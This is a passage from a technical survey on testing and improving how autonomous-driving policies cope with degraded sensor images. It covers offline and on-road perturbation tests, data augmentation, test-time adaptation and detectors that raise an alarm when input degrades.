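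VISTA avoids this problem because its night footage already contains real camera noise and headlights. But re-rendering the scene from a new position can misplace raindrops and dirt on the lens. On a real lens, they stay in the same part of the image when the car moves sideways, but software that treats every recorded pixel as part of the scene shifts them along with the road. The same error affects the reflection of a low sun. Re-rendered video is therefore better suited to testing nightfall than a dirty lens. To test a dirty lens, the tester can re-render a clean recording and then add the dirt.

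The scoring software also needs checking, including Bench2Drive's comfort measure, which testers might use to detect the swerving that noise causes. *Comfortably Stuck* reports that the measure's code uses the wrong sampling rate, smoothing window and angular units for CARLA's recordings and miscalculates the car's rate of turn. As a result, stretches of genuine driving fail limits that a human driver would pass, and a policy that stood still when given degraded images could score as more comfortable than one that kept driving. The paper's corrections work on existing recordings, so testers can recalculate old comfort scores without rerunning the simulations.

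Few studies compare simulated sensor faults with real ones. *S2R-Bench* does so using faults recorded on real roads in different weather and light, but it tests perception methods, not driving policies. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* alters the live images of a physical car, which avoids rendered scenery and simplified vehicle motion, but the perturbations are still artificial.

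## Whether cheaper tests predict what a real car does

The most direct way to learn how a degraded image changes driving is to degrade the images a real car receives as it drives. That is slow and can damage the car, so developers would rather answer most questions on a computer. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, published by Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco in July 2026, is the most thorough check so far of the extent to which they can. It compares the results of applying the same perturbations to recordings and to a moving car.

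### Three levels of testing

The cheapest test is the open-loop test on recorded data. It can run slower than real time, so a tester can try every perturbation at every severity.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing feeds recorded images to the car's own computer as if they came from the live cameras. This is still an open-loop test, but it reveals delays that don't matter in an offline run. It occupies the computer for as long as the recording lasts.

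In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, software intercepts each live image, perturbs it and passes it to the policy, which drives the real car. The car's actual steering and tires therefore affect what the policy sees next. The test requires a street or track, an instrumented car and someone ready to take over. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco carried out 298 tests at each of the first two levels but only 119 at the third. Their road testing still took more than 48 hours, spread over several months.

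### The Passat and the 33-millisecond limit

The test car, a Volkswagen Passat, drove at a fixed 20 km/h along a 450-meter public street with three curves and no lane markings, where parked cars partly block the right lane. One of the two systems tested was a steering network modeled on DAVE-2 and trained on 292,000 images from 150 drives along the same street. The other was a modular system that groups lidar points into obstacles and plans a path around them on a map. Of the 72 perturbations, 41 were for the camera, taken from an extended version of PerturbationDrive, and 31 were for the lidar.

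The camera delivers 30 images per second, so a perturbation must finish within about 33 milliseconds or images pile up. The fog perturbation took 288 milliseconds on average, during which almost nine new images arrived. The team could have skipped those images, but the network would then have steered only three or four times a second, and the car would have moved at least 1.6 meters since each image was taken. If the car had then hit something, the team could not have told whether the fog or the delay caused it.

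Fog, rain, photon noise, zoom blur and phase scrambling were too slow to use in the road test. Leaving out fog, rain and photon noise is a serious gap in a study of natural disturbances.

The lidar scans five times a second, so its limit was looser, at 200 milliseconds, but 11 of the 31 lidar perturbations took longer than that. Two detailed snow models needed 22 and 36 seconds per scan. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco wrote simpler versions of snow, rain and fog that run in under two milliseconds on average. The system missed more obstacles with their fast rain and fog than with the slow versions, so a tester who speeds up a perturbation should check offline that it still has the same effect.

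A perturbation that meets the limit still adds some delay. Adding frost took up to 23 milliseconds, during which the Passat moved 13 centimeters. At 100 km/h the car would move 63 centimeters in that time, so a tester would need a comparison run with clean images delayed by the same amount.

### How well the offline results carried over

On the road, the team first tested each perturbation at severity 5 and tried lower levels only if the car failed. Of the 36 camera perturbations that were fast enough, 15 caused a failure. Artificial sun glare made the car turn too little in a curve at severities 3 to 5. Darkening caused a failure only at severity 5, and brightening caused none.

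The offline measure was the mean squared difference between the network's steering for perturbed images and its steering for clean ones. Its rank correlation with the failure rate on the road was 0.56 (95 percent confidence interval 0.46 to 0.64). The largest single steering deviation had a similar correlation, 0.55. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco listed the five worst combinations of perturbation and severity offline and the five worst on the road, and no combination appeared on both lists.

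That last result is weaker evidence against offline testing than it seems. The published table gives one outcome per severity, so the failure rate for each combination appears to be either 0 or 100 percent. About 36 combinations tie for worst, so any choice of the worst five is arbitrary. Even if all five combinations on the offline list had failed on the road, five drawn at random from the 36 would include none of them about 45 percent of the time.

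Grouping the 36 perturbations by offline error is more informative. The error is averaged over the five severities and measured in squared radians at the steering wheel.

| Average offline error | Perturbations driven on the road | Caused a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1.0 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.10 to 1.0 | 22 | 9 |
| Below 0.10 | 8 | 0 |

The offline test was right about the extremes. In the middle group, which contains most of the perturbations, it was of little help.

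Offline results predicted road failures less well for the lidar system. The share of obstacles it lost offline had a rank correlation of 0.40 with failures on the road. When laser points were randomly removed, the system kept 74 percent of its detections, and the car still finished at the highest severity. Impulse noise left 96 percent of detections intact, but the car failed at all three severities. During the drives, the system briefly stopped detecting parked vehicles and then detected them again, which can disrupt planning even when the average detection rate is high.

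### Why a mild offline error can end in a crash

The table below shows some of the camera results. The last two columns cover only runs that the car completed, so they describe severity 2 for glass blur and severity 5 for raindrops.

| Perturbation | Average offline error | Severities that failed | Average distance from normal path | Steering jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun glare | 1.27 | 3–5 | 0.83 m | 8.4 |
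| Raindrops | 0.80 | None | 1.11 m | 3.3 |
| Histogram equalization | 0.65 | None | 1.27 m | 13.1 |
| Darkening | 0.56 | 5 | 0.84 m | 8.2 |
| JPEG artifacts | 0.35 | 3–5 | 0.78 m | 5.6 |
| Glass blur | 0.23 | 3–5 | 1.29 m | 7.1 |
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | 5 | 0.83 m | 5.5 |

Glass blur, which distorts the image like textured glass, caused little error in offline tests, but it made the car turn too sharply and fail at three severities. Raindrops caused more than three times as much offline error as glass blur, but the car finished even at the highest severity.

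Bias is part of the explanation, because a steady error can do more harm than an alternating one with the same mean squared error, as the earlier drift example showed. The car finished with glass blur at only one severity, where it was farther from its normal path than with any other camera perturbation.

Histogram equalization, which stretches the contrast of an image, produced the most jitter of any camera perturbation, but the car still finished, presumably because many of the steering errors canceled out. The car also strayed almost as far from its path as it did with glass blur, so bias and jitter don't fully explain its behavior.

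Location also affected the results. Most of the camera failures fell into five clusters along the street, three of them in the middle of the route. In one, the car began to recover after a curve but still drifted into the parked cars. With the high-pass filter, which keeps edges and removes smooth areas, the car completed 96 percent of the route before it hit something. This run would have counted as a success if the route had been about 15 meters shorter.

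An average over a whole recording hides brief steering errors, even large ones. Suppose a perturbation turns the steering wheel one radian (57 degrees) too far for one second of the 128-second recording and has no other effect. This adds less than 0.01 to the mean squared error. If the front wheels turn one degree for every 15 at the steering wheel, the car moves 37 centimeters sideways in that second and ends up pointing 7.5 degrees off course. If the error isn't corrected, the car is more than a meter off its line a second later. The policy may have time to recover on an empty, straight road, but not beside a parked car.

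### How much one street can establish

About a third of the camera failures were "erratic starts", in which the steering swung so violently that the test could not begin. Such failures are almost as easy to detect in a recording as in a real car, so the correlation of 0.56 may overstate how well offline error predicts failures that occur while the car is driving.

Starting tests at severity 5 and working down saves runs, but it assumes that a higher severity is always harder. For an overlay of drawn edges, the offline error was largest at the lowest severities. The car passed at severity 5, and Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco count the overlay among the cases where a strong offline effect did no harm on the road, but the offline effect was weakest at the severity they tested.

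The network was small and had been trained on the same street, although the team trained it in autumn and tested it in winter. The car drove at a fixed 20 km/h, which gave it more time to correct an error than it would have in normal traffic. The fixed speed also meant the test could not show a dangerous response seen in some recorded and simulated tests, where a policy drives faster when its images are degraded. The results are good evidence that offline and road tests can disagree, but the exact correlation may not hold for a large multi-camera planner on a motorway.

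The artificial perturbations are another limit, because the synthetic raindrops were probably too easy. In a separate experiment on retraining, the original network was tested on the full street with real raindrops and failed all three runs, each time at least 150 meters in. The car had passed with synthetic raindrops at the highest severity. That run skipped the first 70 meters of the street, but the failures with real drops came well after that point.

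### What other cars and simulators add

A larger experiment found a closer link between results on recordings and driving on the road. *LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Aidla and colleagues, 2022) tested steering networks in a full-size Lexus on narrow Estonian rally roads and measured the distance between interventions by the safety driver. Over 17 test drives, this distance had a correlation of −0.76 with the steering error on recordings from the same road and season. Its correlation with the unsteadiness of the steering on those recordings, which can be measured without comparing it to a human driver's steering, was −0.72. Combining the two measures gave −0.82, though the improvement over steering error alone could be due to chance.

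These correlations are not directly comparable with the Passat's. Tampuu, Aidla and colleagues compared different networks, some of them much worse because of a moved sensor or swapped color channels, and a wide range of quality makes a strong correlation easier to obtain. The recordings were less useful for predicting how similar networks would drive. Two camera networks that differed only in their training run had steering errors of 6.72 and 6.68 degrees, yet one drove 2.1 kilometers per intervention and the other 1.2. There were only four and seven interventions, so some of that gap is luck. The team also noticed that shifting the image crop by a single pixel changed where on the road the car drove.

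Failures in closed-loop simulation may not carry over to a real car either. Snow was among the most damaging perturbations for a DAVE-2 network in Udacity's simulator, as was contrast in Donkey Car's. Neither perturbation caused the real Passat to fail, even at severity 5.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, traced such disagreements using a small Donkey Car and a simulated copy of it. On one track with obstacles near a curve, a steering network passed all five real runs but failed all five simulated ones. In an unfamiliar room, it failed all three real runs but passed all three simulated ones. They also fed simulated images to the real car, a setup they call "vehicle-in-the-loop" even though it uses no live images. On the obstacle track, this setup reproduced the false failures. Live camera images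 with virtual obstacles drawn in reproduced the real outcome in both places. For this network, the simulated images caused more of the disagreement than the simulated motion did, which is a good reason to perturb live images.

Research on steering networks in simulation suggests that offline tests miss failures more often than they raise false alarms. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) found that offline tests missed many safety violations, while large offline errors always led to severe violations. The Passat's results agree for the six largest offline errors, but the fairly large errors from raindrops and histogram equalization were false alarms.

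Some offline measures predict driving better than others. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared planners' published scores. Across eight planners, the PDM Score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the Driving Score on Bench2Drive, whereas path error had no significant correlation across seven planners. The PDM Score result is encouraging, but the driving was simulated and the images were clean, and a planner's response to glare may be harder to predict than its overall quality.

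### Test halls, rain plants and real weather

Physical test facilities can put real fog or a wet lens between the light and the sensor. The Japan Automobile Research Institute (JARI) runs the *Specific Environment Area*, a 200-meter, three-lane indoor course where testers can reproduce rain, fog, backlight and evening light. Its general lighting ranges from 200 to 1,600 lux, while direct sunlight is around 100,000 lux, so that lighting cannot recreate the jump in brightness at a tunnel exit. AstaZero's *Dry Zone* in Sweden has a 700-meter indoor track where the light and road surface stay the same all year. The track is long enough for about 50 seconds of driving at 50 km/h.

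Testers can use fog chambers to check the synthetic fog that was too slow for the Passat. Segonne and Duthon (2023), in *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin*, filmed 100 pedestrians in a 30-meter French chamber, in clear air and in fog, then added synthetic fog to the clear images with the standard distance formula. Visibility in that formula is about 3/β, so a β of 0.03 per meter corresponds to 100 meters, and a tester can set the chamber and the software to the same visibility.

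At a visibility of 23 meters, a pedestrian detector scored 6 to 13 percent lower in simulated fog than in fog produced in a test chamber. The simulated fog looked denser, possibly because the software's estimate of the background brightness was wrong. Visibility in the chamber also drifted between 19 and 26 meters. The chamber is 30 meters long, which is enough to test a detector but far too short for driving at normal speeds.

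Rain is harder to standardize. The outdoor facility described in *The Rain Test Domain* (2025) sprinkles 600 square meters to test vehicle sensors in controlled rain. But controlling the amount of water does not fully control the image. Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026) observed fixed targets with stationary sensors in natural weather for two years in *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*. On one day, drops on the camera's window during light rain at times blurred the image more than an earlier downpour had. They add that artificial rain often doesn't match the droplets and spatial variation of real rain. Their sensors stood in a field, without the road spray and airflow that wet a moving car's camera.

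Testers can use a low sun on any open track, and they can calculate when it will line up with the road. But it moves about 2.5 degrees across the sky in ten minutes, five times its own width, so only a few runs will have nearly the same glare. Testers comparing policies should therefore alternate between them instead of finishing all the runs with one before starting the next.

### An order for the tests

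Guan and colleagues recommend supporting any claim about a driving policy with at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test with reactive traffic. For degraded images, testers should start with the recordings and apply every perturbation at every severity. They should record the average steering change, along with each change's direction, jitter and place on the route. If a mild perturbation causes a large change, developers should investigate before they test the policy in a real car.

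Next, the tester runs a replay on the car's computer, with the policy and the perturbation active together, to measure the total delay. Simulation can then show whether the policy recovers from its errors.

The road test should include both the worst cases from the earlier levels and a random sample of those that looked harmless. Without that sample, testers can't estimate how often the earlier levels miss a failure. On the Passat, pixelation and the high-pass filter each had an average offline error of only 0.10, but both caused a failure at severity 5.

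Important settings also need repeated runs, because a policy that fails half the time has an even chance of passing a single run. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a policy fails in fewer than one run in ten requires 29 independent runs in a row without a failure. On the Passat's route, that takes roughly half an hour of driving per setting, not counting return trips. This is practical for a handful of settings but not for all 41 camera perturbations at five severities.

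Tests in real rain, mud and low sun should come last, on a closed track where possible. If real drops stop a policy that passed with synthetic ones, as happened with the Passat, the tester should make the synthetic drops more realistic and rerun the recorded tests.

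## Whether training on degraded images makes a policy robust

When a test shows that blur or glare makes a policy drive worse, the usual remedy is data augmentation, adding altered copies of training images so that the policy learns to handle the alteration. Augmentation is easy and often works, but it changes what can be concluded from a later test that uses the same alterations.

### How augmentation works and what to hold out

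The developer starts with a recorded image and the path that the human driver took. Software blurs or darkens a copy of the image, and the developer pairs the copy with the same path. Training then adjusts the network to reduce its average error over all versions. With one blurred and one darkened copy, it minimizes

[ℓ(f(I), H) + ℓ(f(I_blur), H) + ℓ(f(I_dark), H)] / 3,

where I is the original image, f is the policy, H is the human's path and ℓ measures how far the planned path is from it. A network can lower this error by relying on features that survive the alteration, such as the broad outline of the road. It can also learn what a lane line looks like after this particular blur, which may be of little use against snow.

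Like DeepTest's steering rule, this pairing is valid only if the alteration doesn't change how the car should drive. If the copy shows dense fog but the path comes from a clear day, the policy learns to maintain clear-day speed in poor visibility. Training on dense fog therefore requires slower target paths.

A test that reuses the training perturbations mostly measures whether the training worked. A fairer test also includes perturbations that the developer held out of training, and the result depends on how much these differ from the training ones. For a policy trained on ordinary blur, a stronger version of that blur is the easiest held-out test. Motion blur is closely related to ordinary blur, while compression and sensor noise are different types of degradation.

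Whether a test uses perturbations that a model saw in training can reverse a comparison between two models. DriveBase+, which Fu and colleagues trained on blurred and dimmed images, lost an average of 0.31 PDM Score points under those two perturbations, compared with 1.44 for the released Qwen-Drive. Under fog, rain, snow and overexposure, which DriveBase+ had not trained on, it lost 2.36 points and Qwen-Drive lost 1.00.

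Developers can also use a held-out perturbation to select a model without training on it. Fu and colleagues kept seven of their nine perturbations out of training, but they picked the final version of DriveBase+ partly by its average score under all nine. Those seven were therefore not fully unseen, although making the choice on separate drives limits the problem.

### Training on blur and dimming

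For their controlled experiments, Fu and colleagues used the design of the smaller ReCogDrive model, in which a vision-language model with about 2 billion parameters feeds a planner with 34 million. They left the vision-language model unchanged and trained only the planner to imitate human paths. They trained one planner on clean images and another on equal parts clean images, images with a blur radius of 4 pixels, and images at half brightness.

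Augmentation cut the average drop in score under blur and dimming from 2.20 to 0.38 points. It did not lower the score on clean images, which was 86.82 with augmentation and 86.70 without. In the training run where Fu and colleagues compared the held-out perturbations (motion blur, JPEG compression and noise), augmentation reduced the average drop by 0.61 points, almost entirely because the score fell less under motion blur.

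They also retrained the planner with each perturbation alone. Training only on dimmed images left an average drop of 1.36 points. Training only on blurred images left a drop of 0.38 points, the same as the combined training, but lowered the score on clean images by 0.41 points. Dimming had done little damage before retraining, so most of the headline improvement comes from better performance under blur.

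The table below compares the two planners after both had a final stage of reinforcement learning on clean images. The values are drops in PDM Score. Those for the two stronger perturbations come from a single training run, and the others are averages of two runs.

| Perturbation | Relation to the training images | Drop without augmentation | Drop with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, radius 4 | Same | 4.42 | 1.40 |
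| Half brightness | Same | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Blur, radius 6 | Stronger | 12.38 | 5.45 |
| Quarter brightness | Stronger | 1.99 | 1.56 |
| Motion blur | Same family | 2.82 | 1.25 |
| JPEG compression | Different kind | 1.33 | 1.14 |
| Gaussian noise | Different kind | 1.14 | 0.82 |
| Fog | Different kind | 2.63 | 1.99 |
| Rain | Different kind | 2.15 | 2.16 |
| Snow | Different kind | 5.30 | 5.03 |
| Overexposure | Opposite of dimming | 0.35 | 0.45 |

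Augmentation more than halved the drop under every type of blur, including one stronger than any in training. The drop under that stronger blur was still large, at 5.45 points, so passing a test at the training strength is weak evidence that a policy can handle stronger blur. Snow was the most harmful perturbation other than blur, and augmentation barely changed its effect. Augmentation helped modestly with fog, perhaps because fog, like blur, softens edges.

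The same augmentation also reduced AutoVLA's average drop under blur and dimming from 2.03 to 0.72 points. For OpenDriveVLA, a planner tested on nuScenes, it halved an already small increase in path error, from 1.0 to 0.5 centimeters. With the augmentation, OpenDriveVLA also had a lower path error on real night scenes in both training runs, which is encouraging but doesn't show whether it would drive more safely at night.

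Transfer may be limited partly because the vision-language model is left unchanged. The planner can learn to interpret damaged features, but the features remain just as damaged. DriveBase+ uses an 8-billion-parameter version of the model and adjusts it through about 12 million added parameters. Fu and colleagues compared it with a control that received the same amount of extra training on the same augmented images but kept the model unchanged. Under blur of radius 6 and quarter brightness, DriveBase+ lost 1.31 points on average and the control lost 1.97. When they adjusted the model on clean images only, the average loss was 2.27 points, so the adjustment helped only when combined with augmentation.

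They then added motion blur, compression and noise to the training images. This did not make the unchanged model more robust to stronger versions of these three perturbations, but the adjusted model lost 0.45 points less on them than before. Its average drop in the weather and overexposure tests also shrank by 0.31 points, although its training included none of those four perturbations. More varied augmentation can apparently help a little with unfamiliar perturbations if the training can change how the network processes the image.

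### What reinforcement learning undid

Reinforcement learning undid some of the robustness the smaller planner had gained. In this stage, the planner produces eight plans for each clean image, a program scores them with a reward based on the PDM Score, and training makes the higher-scoring plans more likely. The average drop under blur and dimming rose from 0.38 to 0.84 points.

Fu and colleagues traced the increase under blur mainly to time to collision and at-fault collisions, which accounted for 0.58 and 0.28 points. A smaller loss of progress offset 0.29 points. They argue that the policy learns to pursue progress and keeps doing so on degraded images, where this uses up its safety margin. This is plausible because the reward gives progress twice as much weight as the PDM Score does.

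To keep the planner from changing too much, the training pulls it toward an earlier planner that had never trained on degraded images, which may also have contributed to the loss of robustness. When Fu and colleagues used the augmented planner as the reference instead, the drop on a separate set of development scenes was 0.44 points rather than 0.61, but the score on clean images was 0.27 points lower. Some of the loss of robustness may therefore be ordinary forgetting.

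Reinforcement learning raised the planner's score on blurred images from 86.29 to 89.65, but it raised the score on clean images even more, so the drop between the two grew. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the same stage did not significantly increase the drop.

Mixing degraded images into the reinforcement learning did not reliably improve robustness. It made a planner without earlier augmentation more robust, but in the development scenes it increased the augmented planner's drop from 0.61 to 1.52 points. Also training the planner to reproduce its best clean-image plan from the degraded copy worked better. This reduced the average drop under blur and dimming to 0.19 points, but it did not reduce the drop under the held-out perturbations. A robustness result therefore applies only to the version tested, and developers need to repeat the test after every later training stage, even one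 that uses only clean images.

### The retrained Volkswagen network

The road experiment in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* had much more favorable results. The researchers roughly doubled the training set by adding one altered copy of each image, with a perturbation and severity chosen at random from their camera tests. They then drove the original and retrained steering networks alternately along the full street, three times in each condition.

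| Real condition | Closest synthetic perturbation in retraining | Original network, runs completed | Retrained network, runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None needed | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | No direct equivalent | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windshield | Splatter | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The retrained network completed all 12 runs in difficult conditions, while the original failed 11 of them. In the sun, the original hit something in every run, twice after only about 14 percent of the route. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Retraining did not harm normal driving. The car's average distance from its reference path was 1.02 meters with the retrained network and 1.18 meters with the original.

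This result is consistent with the finding that augmentation transfers poorly to a different kind of perturbation, because the retraining set already contained synthetic versions of three of the four real conditions (glare, raindrops and splatter). The experiment shows that training on crude synthetic effects can prepare a network for the real ones, which Fu and colleagues' main experiments did not test. This is useful because developers can generate synthetic glare in any amount.

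The wet road comes closest to a held-out condition, because none of the perturbations reproduces reflections from the road surface. The original network had both of the failures in the six wet-road runs, but this is weak evidence, because it would happen by chance one time in five if retraining made no difference.

The two experiments also differ in the variety of their training images and in which layers were trained. The Volkswagen experiment used dozens of perturbations and trained all the network's layers. Fu and colleagues' extra experiments suggest that both choices should improve robustness.

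The retrained network also drove on the same street shown in its training images, so it may have needed only a few familiar cues to steer from a smeared image. On an unfamiliar street, it would have to work out the road's shape from the smeared image. The speed was fixed, so the network only had to steer.

The experiment had no control network with the same amount of extra training on clean images, so some of the improvement could come from the additional training. The slightly better driving in normal conditions is consistent with that. A stronger experiment would retrain one network without glare, another without raindrops and splatter, and a third on clean images only, then drive all of them on a second street. Each condition would also need more runs, because three successes in three runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

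### Adapting to darkness and blur with RoCA

Augmentation works only if the developer can imitate the degradation in advance. *RoCA* describes a way to adapt a trained planner to a new setting, such as another city or worse lighting, using images from that setting.

The planner first converts each scene into a vector, e. RoCA learns a library of typical scene vectors, B, and pairs each one with a path that a human drove. For a new scene it selects a group of similar maneuvers and predicts a path with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that makes predictions from similar examples:

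path = w̄ + k(e, B) · K⁻¹ · (W − w̄),

where W contains the group's stored paths, w̄ is their average, k(e, B) measures how similar the new scene is to each stored one, and K contains the similarities among the stored scenes. The method also gives a variance, which grows as the new scene becomes less like the stored ones. During training, RoCA's path serves as an additional target for the planner. In the new setting it can stand in for a missing human path. The finished planner can drive without the library, so RoCA adds no computation in the car.

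The paper covers degraded images as well as new cities, and reports that adaptation with RoCA works better than ordinary further training. A better method would be most useful in low light, because ordinary further training improved both of SparseDrive's measures on blurred images but only its path error on dark ones.

If darkness hides a pedestrian, RoCA's vector for the scene may resemble that of an empty street, and its library will then supply a path for an empty street with little sign of uncertainty. The paper says its training gives more weight to uncertain predictions, but the published formula divides each error by the variance, which gives uncertain predictions less weight.

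If the developer adapts the planner before release, the result is a new fixed policy. The developer then needs to test it on dark images not used in the adaptation, count collisions separately, and repeat the clear-weather tests. RoCA can also adapt a planner during use, which raises the same problem as the method below.

### A policy that changes while it drives

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, published in November 2026, presents P²-TTA, a method that adjusts a policy as new images arrive. It changes only the scale and offset values in selected normalization layers, which keep the network's internal signals within a usable range. These values make up about 30,000 of UniAD's 132 million parameters.

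At each step, the software tries to reduce

average uncertainty of the detections + ‖p̂ − p‖²,

where p is the car's current position and p̂ is the position that the policy predicts for this moment when it processes the previous frame again. The uncertainty term is largest when the network is undecided about whether an object is present. Reducing it alone could make the network confidently wrong, so the position term checks the plan against the car's actual motion. The software limits the size of each change and keeps it only if it reduces the position error.

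Under the strongest Gaussian noise on nuScenes, the method recovered an average of 36.4 percent of the path error that the noise had added. CoIRL-AD raises that average considerably, because noise had added only 2 centimeters to its path error and the method recovered 94.8 percent of that. The average for the other five models is 24.7 percent. UniAD's path error rose from 0.94 to 1.38 meters under noise, and adaptation brought it down to 1.25. On NAVSIM, where the method could make only one adjustment per scene, it recovered 9.3 percent of the lost PDM Score and made some scenes worse.

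Tests on recordings probably overstate how well this method works. The car's position in a recording comes from the human driver, so the position term carries information about how a competent driver moved. When the policy drives, the car's position results from the policy's own plan. If the policy plans to drift left and the car drifts left, the predicted and actual positions agree, so the software corrects little.

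The closed-loop test on ten Bench2Drive routes is therefore more relevant. The table compares each model under severe noise with and without adaptation.

| Model | Driving Score, without → with | Successful routes | Routes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 68.63 → 74.24 | 4 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| TransFuser++ | 50.01 → 59.34 | 2 → 2 | 7 → 4 |
| TCP-traj | 52.14 → 56.01 | 2 → 3 | 7 → 6 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 40.56 → 45.28 | 1 → 1 | 8 → 8 |
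| DriveTransformer | 38.74 → 43.74 | 3 → 3 | 7 → 7 |

All five Driving Scores rose, but where the researchers had tried several configurations, they reported the one with the highest adapted score, which favors lucky runs. If noise makes these policies as erratic as a half-second delay made the planner in *SWIFT*, a ten-route score would vary by almost 8 points from one set of runs to the next, which is more than most of the gains. A fair repeat would choose the configuration using other routes, then run all 220 routes several times.

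The method also needs time and a reliable position estimate. In the frame-by-frame results on nuScenes, performance did not recover during the first five frames of a scene, or about 2.5 seconds at the dataset's usual two frames per second. That is too slow to help with glare at a tunnel exit. With position errors of about 4 meters and heading errors of about 10 degrees, the method no longer reduced UniAD's path error.

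The main difficulty for a safety test is that the policy keeps changing after it passes. The software keeps each adjusted value within 0.005 of a moving average, but the average can move by up to 0.001 per frame. In the worst case this rule allows, a value could shift by 1 after 1,000 frames in the same direction, which is as large as the typical starting value of a normalization scale. The experiments could not reveal such slow drift because they reset the parameters after every nuScenes scene, which lasts about 20 seconds, and after every NAVSIM sample.

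A tester therefore has to treat the update rule, its limits and the timing of resets as part of the policy. The car should record its parameter values so that engineers can reproduce a failure with the version that was driving. A fixed limit on how far the parameters can move from their original values would narrow the range of policies to test. Tests should include long drives through changing conditions without a reset, and should continue after the images become clear again. Testers should run an unadapted copy on the same drives for comparison. The paper includes a short test of this kind, in which contrast worsened over ten frames and recovered over the next ten while the parameters carried over between frames. Adaptation reduced path error by an average of 9.6 percent across five models, but the 20 frames covered only about ten seconds of driving.

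## Recognizing while driving that the camera cannot be trusted

Even the best-trained policy can fail when fog is too thick or mud covers too much of the lens. The car then needs degradation detection, which recognizes during driving that sensor input has become too poor to rely on. This differs from robustness, the ability to drive well on poor input, and a system can have either ability without the other.

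The retrained Volkswagen network completed all three runs with mud on the windshield, but it outputs a steering angle for every image and cannot indicate when the mud has become too thick. Delcore's *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation* (2026), a master's thesis from the University of Waterloo, presents a separate program that monitors a driving policy and predicts when poor images are making its plans riskier. This monitoring alone does not improve the policy's driving.

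### How software can notice a degraded image

The simplest method is to check image quality. Software can count saturated pixels or measure sharpness from the differences between neighboring pixels. It can also look for patches that stay in place while the scene moves, which suggest dirt on the lens. These checks are fast and easy to inspect, but they don't measure the effect on driving. Halving the brightness lowered AutoVLA's PDM Score by nine points and ReCogDrive's by about half a point, so the same reading should perhaps trigger an alarm with AutoVLA but not with ReCogDrive. Usable images can also fail a check. An empty snowfield has about as few sharp edges as fog, and Aher's health index gave very low scores to two unaltered night clips.

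Unfamiliarity scores compare an image with the training data. A network turns the image into a vector z, and software measures how far z lies from the average training vector μ:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where Σ describes how much the training vectors vary and how their features vary together. With a single feature that averages 10 in training and has a standard deviation of 2, a value of 18 gives D = 4. However, an unfamiliar image can be perfectly readable, such as a street parade in clear daylight. Data augmentation creates the opposite problem. Once a developer has added foggy images to the training set, fog is familiar, so the score may stay low even when fog hides a stopped car.

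A policy can also estimate its own uncertainty. One way is to train several networks and measure how far their planned paths differ, but running them all takes time. VG-SAF, the method presented in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, needs only one network. Along with each path it outputs a number V, and training minimizes

e / V + 2 log V,

where e is the average path error in meters, with its forward and sideways parts added together. For a given error, this expression is smallest when V = e/2, so the network learns to output half the error it expects. If the expected error grows from 0.4 to 2 meters, V should rise from 0.2 to 1. The estimate is only as good as the network's experience of its own errors. Like RoCA's variance, V may stay low when the road only looks empty, for example because glare hides the car ahead.

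Delcore looked for warning signs in a policy's intermediate results, such as the tracked road users and lane map produced by the planner UniAD. A predictor used these results to estimate how far risk had risen above its level in good conditions. Risk was based on how soon, how close and how severe an incident would be. Delcore tested this on UniAD and another planner, ST-P3, under 24 conditions that included weather, lighting and sensor failures. The early stages of processing gave the most informative signals.

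When a camera stopped working, the planner UniAD detected nothing, while ST-P3 reported objects that weren't there. An alarm that looks for erratic detections could therefore catch ST-P3's failure but miss UniAD's, because UniAD's output looks the same as it would on an empty road. Delcore also found that predictors trained on severe conditions worked in milder ones, while those trained on mild conditions failed badly in severe ones. An alarm trained only on drizzle and dusk may therefore fail in the severe conditions where the driver most needs it.

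The last method is to compare different sensors. Suppose the camera places the car ahead at 60 meters with a standard error of 3 meters, and radar places it at 48 meters with a standard error of 0.5. The difference is 12 meters, while the expected spread is only

√(3² + 0.5²) ≈ 3 meters.

A gap four times the expected spread is very unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison shows that something is wrong but not which sensor is faulty, and it can miss a problem that affects both, such as fog that blinds the camera and the lidar. A car with only cameras can compare overlapping views, but fog usually degrades all of them.

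### Missed alarms and false alarms

A missed alarm occurs when the system gives no warning even though the input is too poor to rely on, and a false alarm occurs when it warns about input that was good enough. Whether input is good enough depends on the policy and the speed. An image that shows a stopped car 60 meters away may be adequate at town speeds but dangerous on a motorway. A more sensitive threshold reduces missed alarms but increases false ones.

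False alarms can easily outnumber genuine ones because cameras work well most of the time. Suppose the camera's input is too poor to trust in one minute out of every 1,000, and an alarm goes off in 95 percent of those minutes and 1 percent of all others. In 10,000 minutes of driving, the alarm would go off in 9.5 of the 10 bad minutes on average, but also in about 100 good ones, so only about 9 percent of its warnings would be genuine. Someone who drives for an hour a day would get about four false alarms a week and would probably start to ignore them.

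If the car brakes whenever the alarm goes off, a false alarm can be dangerous. Drivers' complaints about unneeded braking in Teslas led the US regulator to investigate. It closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The decision concerned the braking in those cars, so it does not show that sudden braking at every false alarm would be acceptable on a busy motorway.

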